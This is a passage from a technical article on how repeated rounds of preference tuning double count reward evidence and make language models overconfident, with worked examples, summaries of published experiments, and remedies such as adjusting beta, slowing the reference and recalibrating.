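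A model can be poorly calibrated without preference tuning. Nakkiran and colleagues' argument requires that the model can predict, before writing, how likely it is to arrive at each answer. That is hard when it reasons before answering, and they found that base models were poorly calibrated when reasoning step by step. Anyone who compared a base model that answers directly with a tuned model that reasons first would therefore mistake an effect of reasoning for an effect of tuning.

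### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame hallucination on the way developers grade models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 points on average by guessing and 0 by saying "I don't know". Developers who select and train models for high scores will therefore favor those that guess.

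Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Each answer looked certain to the reader, but a study that measures confidence by agreement among samples would classify the model as unsure. Grading can thus explain why a model makes flat statements when it is unsure, but this need not make its probabilities more extreme.

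The argument applies to preference tuning only to the extent that annotators or reward models also score a guess above an honest "I don't know". If they do, the first round of tuning already rewards guessing.

### Reward models that favor confident wording

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested reward models for this kind of bias. They took responses from a standard test set for reward models and appended a confidence score from 0 to 10 to each. Some comparisons used two copies of the same response, one with a random score from 7 to 10 and the other with a score from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher confidence score, even when annotators had rejected the response.

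In one experiment, models tuned with PPO or DPO mostly gave scores near the top of the scale when asked for their confidence in answers to common-sense questions. The supervised models they were tuned from used a wider range.

Leng and colleagues retrained a reward model to score high stated confidence above low on good responses, and low above high on bad ones, then used it for PPO. For Llama 3 8B, this lowered the ECE of stated confidence on grade-school mathematics by 6.4 percentage points and raised accuracy by 2.7 points. A control run with the same requests for confidence scores but the original reward model was worse calibrated. So the reward caused at least part of the overconfidence in these models, which had gone through a single round of reinforcement learning.

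Double counting can amplify a reward model's bias toward confident responses. Suppose the reward model adds 0.5 to the score of any response that claims high confidence. At beta = 1, one round of tuning multiplies the odds of such a response by about 1.6. Five rounds multiply them by about 12 if each round uses the previous round's model as its reference.

Leng and colleagues studied stated confidence, so their result doesn't explain the rise in token probabilities on MMLU, where the models gave only a letter. Annotators' preference for assertive answers may also affect those probabilities, but the experiment didn't test that.

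### Preference collapse

*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) proposes a cause that acts directly on the probabilities, called preference collapse. A tuned policy often favors the chosen response over the rejected one more strongly than the annotators did, a mismatch that work on preference matching tries to correct. Xiao, Hou and colleagues argue that this generalizes, so that a model that has learned to put nearly all its probability on one of two responses also puts nearly all of it on one of four answer letters in a multiple-choice question, whether or not that letter is right.

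Three models tuned with DPO had expected calibration errors between 0.156 and 0.201 on medical, science and general-knowledge questions. These measurements show that the models were overconfident, but the link to preference collapse is an inference, because the study used already-tuned models and did not vary how far each one had collapsed. Tuning the same model at several values of beta would test this link better. If preference collapse is the cause, calibration on multiple-choice questions should get worse as beta gets smaller.

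Preference collapse is the proposed cause that is hardest to distinguish from double counting. Ten rounds at beta = 1 with a moving reference produce the same collapse as one round at beta = 0.1, so if collapse damages calibration, double counting damages it in the same way. No one can tell from a finished model's calibration whether its developer chose a small beta or applied the same reward repeatedly.

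### Confidence in the model's own answers

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense tested whether the structure of a conversation also contributes to overconfidence. They showed each model a question with a proposed answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The answer appeared as the user's message in one version and as the model's own earlier reply in the other, with otherwise identical content. They repeated this for all four options of every question.

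The models were more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own. The average difference was 16 percentage points when the researchers measured confidence by the probability of the word "true", 18 when the model stated a percentage, and 27 when it chose a phrase such as "somewhat high". The expected calibration error (ECE) was also higher for answers presented this way, by 10, 18 and 26 points respectively.

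A model's earlier reply adds no evidence to the information the model already had when it wrote the reply. If having that reply in the conversation raises the model's confidence, the model is counting its own output as further evidence. This form of double counting can happen within a single conversation, without a second round of tuning or a moving reference.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that this bias drives the miscalibration they found elsewhere. But the bias can't explain most of their first result, because the model had not yet given any answer, and 13.1 of the 15.8 points of added error appeared without the template that marks which words are the model's own.

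### What double counting predicts

All these causes can operate in one round, so a test for double counting has to measure what further rounds add. The most direct measure is the log-ratio to the original model, log[policy(y)/original(y)]. By the formula for repeated rounds, if the rounds are exact and the reference moves, the difference in this log-ratio between two responses should be K times as large after K rounds as after one. With a fixed reference, the difference should stay the same. A researcher can compute this difference for thousands of pairs of responses and plot the values after round K against those after round 1. If double counting occurs, the points should fall on a straight line through the origin with slope K.

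In the Tülu 3 models, the gap between the logits of the two most likely first tokens widened at every stage, from 1.26 to 1.47, 1.78 and 2.02, although each stage used a different training signal. Growing confidence is therefore not enough to show that the same preference evidence was counted twice. Repeating one reward should have a more specific effect, because the log-odds between every pair of responses would shift further in the same direction and in the same proportion as before.

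The same plot can help distinguish a repeated reward from repeated data. A repeated reward should give slope K for both training pairs and new pairs. Reusing the training pairs also multiplies the noise in their labels, so the difference between them and comparable new pairs should grow.

Calibration error should rise each round if the reference moves, and level off after the first completed round if the reference stays fixed. This prediction holds only if the reward affects the answers being tested and one round already gave the evidence enough weight. When annotators judge a factual question independently, one round can give their votes too little weight, as an earlier example showed, and a second could then improve calibration. A fall in calibration error therefore doesn't rule out that the reward was applied twice.

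The third prediction concerns repair. If K rounds have applied the same reward K times, dividing the log-ratio by K recovers the policy after one round:

repaired(y) is proportional to original(y) × [policyK(y)/original(y)]^(1/K).

Temperature scaling instead divides the policy's whole log-probability, including the part that came from the original model. The table shows the difference for three kinds of factual question with two possible answers, A and B. It assumes that the original model is calibrated and that the annotators' reward is independent evidence about which answer is right. Where the annotators prefer an answer, that evidence favors it by 7 to 3. Under these assumptions, one update at beta = 1 is correct, so the probability it gives A equals the share of questions on which A is right. The last column uses a temperature of 2.35, which exactly corrects the first row.

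| Annotators' evidence | Original model gives A | One round (correct) | Three rounds, moving reference | Log-ratio divided by 3 | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favors A | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| None | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Favors B | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.46 |

On questions where annotators had no preference, the three rounds did not worsen calibration, but temperature scaling makes the model underconfident by flattening the probabilities it had before tuning. Where the evidence favored B, the three rounds changed the model's preferred answer from A to B, and no temperature can change it back. If the three kinds of question are equally common, the three rounds raise the calibration error from zero to 0.18. The best single temperature lowers it only to 0.17, while dividing the log-ratio by 3 returns it to zero.

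In a real model, this division would remove only the error that repetition caused. Any remaining error would have to come from the first round, for example from a reward model that gives higher scores to confident wording or a beta that was too small. The size of the improvement would therefore measure how much of the overconfidence came from double counting.

### What temperature scaling has repaired so far

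Kadavath and colleagues' result suggests that the model they tested resembled a sharpened version of a calibrated one. Xiao, Hou and colleagues found that adjusting the temperature only partly corrected overconfidence in their DPO-tuned models. They fitted a temperature for each model on one set of questions, then applied it to new questions from the same sources and to a separate set of school science questions.

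| Model | ECE, same sources | After temperature scaling | ECE, science questions | After temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Tulu | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.121 | 0.068 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.133 | 0.116 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.132 | 0.099 |

Temperature scaling removed between 42% and 60% of the error on questions from the same sources, and 44%, 12% and 25% on the science questions. A repeated tilt would leave errors of this kind because it changes some answers more than others, but so would a single tilt or any other training that affects subjects unequally.

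Correcting the overconfidence by raising the temperature would not rule out repeated tilting as the cause. Annotators' reward gaps might be proportional to the original model's log-odds, because people tend to like answers to which the model already gave high probability. Each tilt would then multiply the log-odds by a constant, as a temperature below 1 does, and a temperature above 1 can undo it. To tell the explanations apart, researchers need both the original and the tuned model's probabilities, from more than one round.

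### Rising error with a fixed reference

One experiment in *The Alignment Paradox* complicates the prediction about fixed references. The researchers trained the chat version of Mistral 7B with DPO for ten passes over the same 3,000 preference pairs, keeping the reference frozen.

| Passes through the data | Accuracy | Confident errors | First-token margin | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.6% | 1,630 | 3.61 | 0.282 |
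| 2 | 47.2% | 1,745 | 3.75 | 0.301 |
| 3 | 46.8% | 1,890 | 3.92 | 0.324 |
| 5 | 45.8% | 2,045 | 4.12 | 0.354 |
| 8 | 43.8% | 2,409 | 4.38 | 0.391 |
| 10 | 42.9% | 2,137 | 4.51 | 0.410 |

The first-token margin is the gap between the two highest logits at the start of the answer. The expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 0.128, even though the reference model stayed fixed. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, lower accuracy accounts for about a third of the increase and higher confidence for the rest.

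The paper explains the growth with a theorem that the DPO loss has no finite minimum when a pair has only one recorded winner, which is the problem of one-sided labels described earlier. If the labels had recorded annotators' disagreement, a fixed reference would have limited how far the policy could move from it.

Repeated passes through one-sided labels thus also give preference data too much weight, by reusing the pairs without making the tuned model the reference. With a fixed reference, however, the growth should slow, because each pair changes the policy less as the policy learns it. Only resetting the reference restores the pair's full effect. In the experiment, the margin grew by about 0.15 per pass at first and by about 0.07 at the end. A fixed reference should produce this slowdown, but a falling learning rate could also cause it, and the margin on factual questions is only a rough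 substitute for the log-ratio on preference pairs.

The first pass of this training raised the chat model's confident errors only from 1,615 to 1,630, even though the model had already been tuned and served as its own reference. One more light round of tuning on a small dataset doesn't necessarily make overconfidence noticeably worse.

A fair test of the prediction would compare a moving reference with a fixed one after the same number of training steps on the same pairs, using labels that preserve how annotators split. If the amount of training differed, extra passes over the pairs could explain a rise in error under the moving reference.

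In the same paper, Mistral 7B made 1,687 confident errors after SimPO, which uses no reference, and 1,630 after one pass of DPO, which does. Accuracy was 45.4% after SimPO and 47.6% after DPO. This is only weak evidence of the reference's influence, because the differences are small and the two methods differ in more than the reference.

### Calibration over repeated rounds

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured calibration across rounds of self-revision rather than rounds of tuning. In each round, a model answered a multiple-choice question from MMLU, wrote feedback on its answer, and revised the answer using that feedback. The models were Llama 2 7B Chat and a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The researchers measured confidence using token probabilities.

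The reported expected calibration error (ECE) increased over the rounds. High-confidence answers were correct less often by the fifth round than in the first. With plain prompts, accuracy mostly declined for Llama 2, while the reasoning model's accuracy dipped early, then recovered and continued to improve. Where accuracy fell, some of the increase in ECE would have occurred even if confidence had stayed the same.

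The model's weights did not change between these rounds. For some tests, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on examples of self-correction, but they did this in a single supervised run before the rounds began. There was no reward from annotators, no KL penalty and no reference, so the study can't show what a moving reference does. It does show that a model can become overconfident when it repeatedly processes its own output without new information. The mechanism is probably closer to a model's bias toward its own answers than to a repeated tilt, because the earlier answer and the feedback remain in the prompt and the model can treat them as additional evidence.

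*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* compares real rounds of DPO from two starting points, but it measures personality traits instead of calibration. Traits did not grow when each cycle restarted from the initial model, but they did when each cycle began from the latest model and used that model as the reference. A tendency toward expressions of bliss became much stronger with little loss of coherence. The experiments used Qwen3 4B and beta values from 0.025 to 0.4.

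Double counting would produce this pattern, although the comparison measured a trait rather than calibration error. However, the starting point and the reference changed together, as they did in the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, so the comparison can't show which one caused the pattern.

The TUR-DPO comparison described earlier, by contrast, measured calibration but did not match the effective temperature or use the tuned model's own probabilities. A better study would record those probabilities and compute the log-ratio to the original model after each round.

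## Ways to avoid or undo the double count

Dividing the log-ratio by K corrects a finished policy, but a developer can also count each comparison only once during training. One way is to restart from the original model in every round and fit one reward to all the comparisons so far. Wolf and colleagues got their most robust results this way. A developer who prefers a moving reference can get the same policy by making each round's tilt smaller.

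### Raising beta with the number of rounds

The values of 1/beta add up across rounds, so K rounds at K times the original beta apply the reward once in total:

K × 1/(K × beta) = 1/beta.

In the running example, each of five rounds at beta = 5 multiplies A's odds by (7/3)^(1/5), or 1.18. A's probability rises from 20% to 23%, 26%, 29%, 33% and finally 37%, the same as after one round at beta = 1. With exact optimization and the same reward, the restart and the larger beta lead to the same policy.

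They also nearly agree when every round has new annotators. In the earlier example, seven of the first ten pick A, then six of the next ten. Two rounds at beta = 2, each using only its own batch, give A 32%, the same as one tilt by the pooled share. If each round's reward model instead learns from all the comparisons so far, raising beta corrects the total weight but not how it is divided among the batches, so the first batch still counts most.

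This method requires the developer to know K in advance. Without a planned number of rounds, the developer can use k × beta in round k and take as the reference a mixture of the previous policy and the original model:

log reference_k(y) = (1 − 1/k) × log policy_(k−1)(y) + (1/k) × log original(y) + constant.

The policy after each round is then the original model tilted by the average of all rewards so far. In the example, A's probability rises to 37% after the first batch and falls to 32% after the second. The new annotators' preferences correct the earlier estimate, which can't happen with an ordinary moving reference.

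A larger beta keeps each round close to its reference, where training is easier, whereas a restart has to cover the whole distance in one run. But a restart discards the errors of earlier runs. With a moving reference, a larger beta shrinks the reward model's mistakes along with the tilt, but it doesn't shrink the errors that training introduces, so those can still build up.

Raising beta is wrong for rewards that should be added together, such as one for clarity and one for politeness, because it gives each too little weight. The formula doesn't determine which preferences the batches share, so the developer has to judge that.

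At the optimum of the DPO loss, a larger beta keeps the policy closer to its reference, because a smaller change in log-odds is enough to match the annotators' preferences. *TPMM-DPO* warns of the opposite, that a policy may move too far from its reference when beta is large. A developer who lowered beta because of this warning would strengthen the tilt.

### Holding the reference back

Moving the reference slowly toward the policy also reduces the number of times the reward is counted. At the optimum, the policy always contains one more copy of the reward than its reference. If the reference moves a fraction mu of the way toward the policy after each round, it therefore gains mu copies per round, and after K rounds the policy contains 1 + mu × (K − 1) copies.

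Alternatively, the developer can pull the policy back toward an earlier model before the next round and use the result as the new starting point and reference. If the policy keeps 30% of its distance from the original model, the whole accumulated tilt shrinks each time, and the count settles at 0.3/(1 − 0.3) = 0.43. If it instead keeps 30% of its distance from the round's own starting point, only the newest tilt shrinks, so each round adds another 0.3.

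The table's entries are for exact rounds at beta = 1, with the same reward in every round and averaging done on log-probabilities. For the two methods that pull the policy back, the entries describe the model after the pull.

| Next reference | Copies after K rounds | A after 5 rounds | A after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest policy | K | 0.945 | 0.999 |
| Equal average of the original and all later policies | 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/K | 0.63 | 0.75 |
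| 30% of the way from the round's start to its policy | 0.3 × K | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Old reference, moved 10% toward the policy | 1 + 0.1 × (K − 1) | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Original model | 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 30% of the way from the original to the policy | approaches 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

Averaging over past policies only slows the growth of the double count. The count levels off only if every round pulls the model back toward the original and that pull doesn't weaken over time. If each round kept half the model's distance from the original, the count would level off at exactly one copy of the preference evidence.

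Developers usually average the networks' weights, which takes less compute than combining the outputs of several models. *Improved Regret Bound and Experience Replay in Regularized Policy Iteration* (2021) points out that averaging weights is not the same as averaging the functions that the networks compute. Reordering a network's hidden units changes its weights but not its outputs, so two networks that behave alike can have very different weights. Averaging works best for networks whose weights have stayed close together, such as those from rounds of tuning that each start from the last. The counts in the table are therefore only approximate for averaged weights.

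### WARP and other averaged references

*WARP* (Ramé, Ferret et al., 2024) averages model weights in three ways to tune Google's Gemma 7B. During reinforcement learning, the reference model is a running average of the policy's weights and by default moves 1% of the way toward the policy at each step. Each iteration trains two policies separately, on the same prompts in different orders, and merges them. The next iteration starts 30% of the way from the current iteration's starting point to the merged model.

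That last step matches the third row of the table, so the tilt can keep growing from one iteration to the next. Each iteration can also apply the reward more than once, because its reference moves during training. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, derive how far a policy stays ahead of such a reference when the gradient and the curvature of the penalty change slowly. Let c be the share of the remaining distance to the target that one training step would cover with a fixed reference, and mu the share of its distance to the policy that the reference covers per step. The policy's lead settles at

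c/(c + mu)

of a full tilt. The reference keeps following, so the policy continues to gain c × mu/(c + mu) copies of the reward per step.

If c is 0.001 (chosen only for illustration) and mu is 0.01 (WARP's usual value), the policy would contain about 8.2 copies after 9,000 steps, the length of WARP's first iteration. It would contain one copy with a fixed reference and nine with no penalty. If the averaged reference moved a hundred times more slowly, the policy would contain about 1.6 copies. An averaged reference can therefore act almost like a fixed one or almost like having none, depending on how fast it moves relative to the policy.

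Ramé and colleagues intend the penalty to loosen in this way. They found that with a fixed reference, the learned reward leveled off at about −0.62 for beta = 0.1 and −0.46 for beta = 0.01. The reward went higher with the averaged reference at beta = 0.1. This setting did no better than the fixed reference at beta = 0.01 while the policy was close to the original model, but it produced more reward once the policy had moved further away. With no penalty, the KL divergence reached 200 within about 1,000 steps.

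They also had judges compare the models with Mixtral 8x7B, on a scale where 1.5 means "much better" and 0 a tie. Training with the averaged reference alone scored 0.07. The full procedure scored 0.13, 0.16, 0.18, 0.16 and 0.17 after iterations one to five. Any further growth in the tilt after the third iteration did not improve the scores. The model from the third iteration also solved 66.8% of the GSM8K mathematics problems, compared with 55.6% for Google's updated release of Gemma 7B. Each iteration requires at least two reinforcement learning runs.

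Zhang and Ba used an averaged reference mainly for mathematics and for answering questions with a search engine. With their method, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 53.9% on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, compared with 50.8% for the standard method. Part of that gain comes from a new way of estimating the KL penalty.

*TPMM-DPO* uses a weighted average of the policies from all earlier rounds as the reference, which ended the third-round decline described earlier. It chooses the weights by how strongly the merged model prefers the chosen responses in a set of preference pairs, so these pairs help shape both the prior and the update. Used alone, this fit puts nearly all the weight on one policy. Adding a term that rewards spreading the weights raised the win rate from 63.0% to 68.4%, but making the weights almost equal lowered it to 64.8%.

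Averaging may help calibration for reasons unrelated to double counting. *EMAgnet* (2026) reports that Morales-Brotons and colleagues often found better calibration in networks with running-average weights. That finding may not extend to a policy trained against an averaged reference, which is a different model with a stronger tilt.

### Removing old evidence before adding it again

Statisticians sometimes need to return to data they have already used because an early approximation looks poor once more data arrive. Thomas Minka's expectation propagation (2001) lets them do this without counting anything twice. It stores a separate approximate term for each piece of data. To revisit one piece, the method divides its old term out of the posterior, updates the remainder on the actual data for that piece, and replaces the old term with a new one.

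In the data cloning example, a second update on the same observations raised the posterior mean from 0.80 to 0.89. Expectation propagation would first subtract the old term, which restores the prior, so the second update would bring the mean back to 0.80.

The same issue came up in work on networks that learn several tasks in sequence. Training on a new task tends to destroy a network's ability to do the old ones. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) proposed elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes moving each parameter away from its old value, more strongly for parameters that matter more to the old task. For two tasks, this approximates a Bayesian update in which the posterior from task A is the prior for task B. For a third task, the paper suggested using two penalties, one around the solution for A and one around the solution found after B.

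Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, showed that this counts A twice. A penalty was already holding the network near the solution for A when it found its solution for B, so the solution for B already reflects A. His correction is to use a single penalty, centered on the latest solution, whose stiffness is the sum of the stiffnesses for all the earlier tasks.

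A network with one parameter shows the size of the error. Suppose the parameter's best values for tasks A, B and C are 0, 3 and 6, and the tasks deserve equal weight. After training on A and B, the parameter is 1.5. After training on C, it should be 3, the average of the three best values.

| Penalties while learning C | Final value | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
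| One at 0 and one at 1.5, stiffness 1 each | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| One at 1.5, stiffness 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The separate penalties wrongly give A half of B's share, but checking only the total weight would not reveal this because it is three in both rows. Huszár adds that researchers who tune the strength of each penalty may partly cancel the bias without noticing it.

He ran no experiments, but Ritter, Botev and Barber (2018) tested the correction in *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*. They trained a small network on 50 versions of a handwritten-digit dataset, each with its pixels rearranged differently. The single penalty preserved accuracy better than separate penalties, especially when the stiffness was calculated without interactions between parameters. Including those interactions improved accuracy more than removing the double count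 did, and brought the average above 90%.

Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues (2018), in *Progress & Compress*, note that a single penalty does not tie the network to its solutions for the oldest tasks, so it performs less well on them. The Bayesian argument holds only if the penalty describes the old losses accurately, and for a real network the penalty is only a local approximation.

Huszár also explains how to return to an old dataset by splitting the single penalty into one per task, with each center corrected for the influence of the others. In the example, B's corrected center is (2 × 1.5 − 1 × 0)/1 = 3, which is B's own best value. Dropping B's penalty leaves only A's, and the network can then learn B again as if for the first time. This requires storing a penalty for every task. Schwarz and colleagues instead keep one accumulated stiffness and multiply it by a number gamma below 1 before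 each update. Their method works without identifying which task has returned, but it weakens the evidence from every task. If the same dataset returned every time, its weight would approach 1/(1 − gamma) copies instead of one, which is two copies at gamma = 0.5.

### Dividing out a policy's earlier tilt

The same subtraction works for policies, at least in theory. If round j reached its optimum, its contribution is policy_j(y)/policy_(j−1)(y), apart from a constant. To remove it from the latest policy, the developer can use the reference

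log reference(y) = log policy_K(y) − log policy_j(y) + log policy_(j−1)(y).

In the example with two batches of annotators, two rounds at beta = 1 with a moving reference raised A to 47%. Suppose the developer then learns that someone recorded the first batch's choices wrongly. Dividing out the first round lowers A to 27%, which is what the second batch alone would have produced. The developer can then run a round on the corrected first batch, starting from the resulting model.

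The corrected reference does not have to sum to one, because a constant factor changes neither the DPO loss nor the best policy in reinforcement learning. For a fixed set of pairs, the developer can compute each model's log-probabilities once and store them. Sampling from the corrected reference would be harder, but training can start from an existing model instead.

The main burden is storing the policy from before and after each round. The log-ratio between them also includes everything else that changed in that round, such as training errors and shifts on unrelated prompts. Removing those changes usually helps, but later rounds may depend on them. A later round's training pairs may also come from responses that only the removed round made likely. If two batches express the same preference, removing the round trained on one leaves what the model learned from the other.

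In Pre-DPO, the reference model for the second run has already been trained on the preference pairs. Expectation propagation would divide out their effect, leaving the original model as the reference. The second run would then be a second pass of ordinary DPO, the control that scored lower than Pre-DPO on AlpacaEval 2. Correct counting may therefore lower scores on that benchmark, though win rates don't penalize double counting.

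### Splitting the pairs

A developer can also shape the reference with one half of the pairs and update it with the other half. No comparison then enters twice, so an annotator's accidental choice can't influence both the prior and the update. Both halves still express the same preferences, however, so the second round adds a second tilt. Suppose the developer has 20 choices between A and B, from a population that prefers A by 70 to 30:

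| Procedure | Average shift in log-odds | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Ten choices, used in two rounds at beta = 1 | 1.69 | 1.4 |
| Ten choices in each of two rounds at beta = 1 | 1.69 | 1.0 |
| Ten choices in each of two rounds at beta = 2 | 0.85 | 0.5 |
| All 20 choices in one round at beta = 1 | 0.85 | 0.5 |

Splitting reduces the noise, while the larger beta corrects the weight. With both changes, the result matches one round on all the pairs.

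Splitting the data avoided the double count completely in the schools example, where the analyst built the top school's prior from the other four. Tuning comes close to this if the developer splits the data by prompt and the preferences are specific to each prompt, because the reference then contains little of the reward that tuning will add. If a preference is general, both halves of the data are evidence about it, as with the preferences that Kim and colleagues' two datasets shared.

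### Repairing calibration afterwards

Other methods leave the rounds unchanged and correct the finished model's confidence. Temperature scaling takes the least computation, because it fits only one number to questions with known answers. Calibration-aware fine-tuning trains the tuned model further with an objective that includes calibration. Xiao, Hou and colleagues proposed it alongside their account of preference collapse.

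*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares both with a new method, CALM, which has two linked levels. The lower level trains the network to give correct answers, while a scale and a shift for every token in the vocabulary adjust its outputs. The upper level sets those scales and shifts to make the model's predictions on other questions as spread out as possible, and the lower level is meant to keep this from ruining accuracy. The upper level needs no correct answers, but it assumes that the model starts out overconfident.

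The main test measured calibration on multiple-choice exam questions after training on general instructions. The table gives the ECE and, in percentage points, the change in accuracy under CALM.

| Model | Tuned model | Temperature scaling | Calibration-aware fine-tuning | CALM | Accuracy change, CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Tulu | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.171 | 0.105 | −2.35 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.175 | 0.038 | +0.25 |
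| Olmo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.181 | 0.088 | −0.75 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.204 | 0.082 | −8.2 |

Temperature scaling made calibration worse for two of the four models on these unfamiliar questions. When Jin and colleagues fitted the temperature to questions like those in the test, the ECE fell to between 0.022 and 0.059, lower than with CALM on every model. Temperature scaling may therefore be enough for a developer who knows what users will ask.

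CALM transfers better than calibration-aware fine-tuning. When the models trained on one set of open-ended questions and answered another, CALM lowered the average calibration error from 0.085 to 0.067, while calibration-aware fine-tuning raised it to 0.111 even at its best settings. Xiao and Hou worked on both methods, so the older one was not tested by a rival team. However, Mistral lost 8.2 points of accuracy with CALM, and the Llama model's average on five general benchmarks fell from 72.8% to 67.0%. Results for those two models also varied more between random seeds. The link between the levels seems to matter, because a version without it reduced Mistral's accuracy from 59.8% to 25.8%.

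Developers without labeled answers can calibrate a tuned model against the original. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe a method by Luo and colleagues (2025) that does this using the base model's confidence, which is better calibrated. This is attractive after several rounds of tuning because the base model contains no copies of the reward. But if annotators supplied real evidence about an answer, the tuned model should keep one copy. In the earlier example, the original model gave the answer 60% and a single correct update raised it to 78%. Matching the original's confidence would remove that update along with the excess.

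Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose an even simpler way to correct stated confidence, which is to show the model its own answer as if the user had written it. This requires no training and removes the extra confidence that models place in their own replies. It corrects a double count within the conversation but not the one in the weights.

None of these repairs restores the correct weight of the annotators' judgements. Ten rounds with a moving reference raise the probability of A to 99.9%, whereas one correct update would give 37%. Temperature scaling can lower 99.9% toward 50% but never below it, because it can't make B the more probable response. Like the variance correction in data cloning, it restores the spread but not the influence of the prior. Fine-tuning on exam questions wouldn't be expected to produce 37% either, since neither A nor B is the right answer. Preference matching does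 set a target for such prompts, but that target would be 70%.

Restarting, raising beta and dividing out old tilts change the weight given to the preference evidence, but they don't remove any overconfidence that a single round produces. A developer who needs to fix both problems should correct the double count first and calibrate last, because another round of preference tuning would shift the probabilities again.
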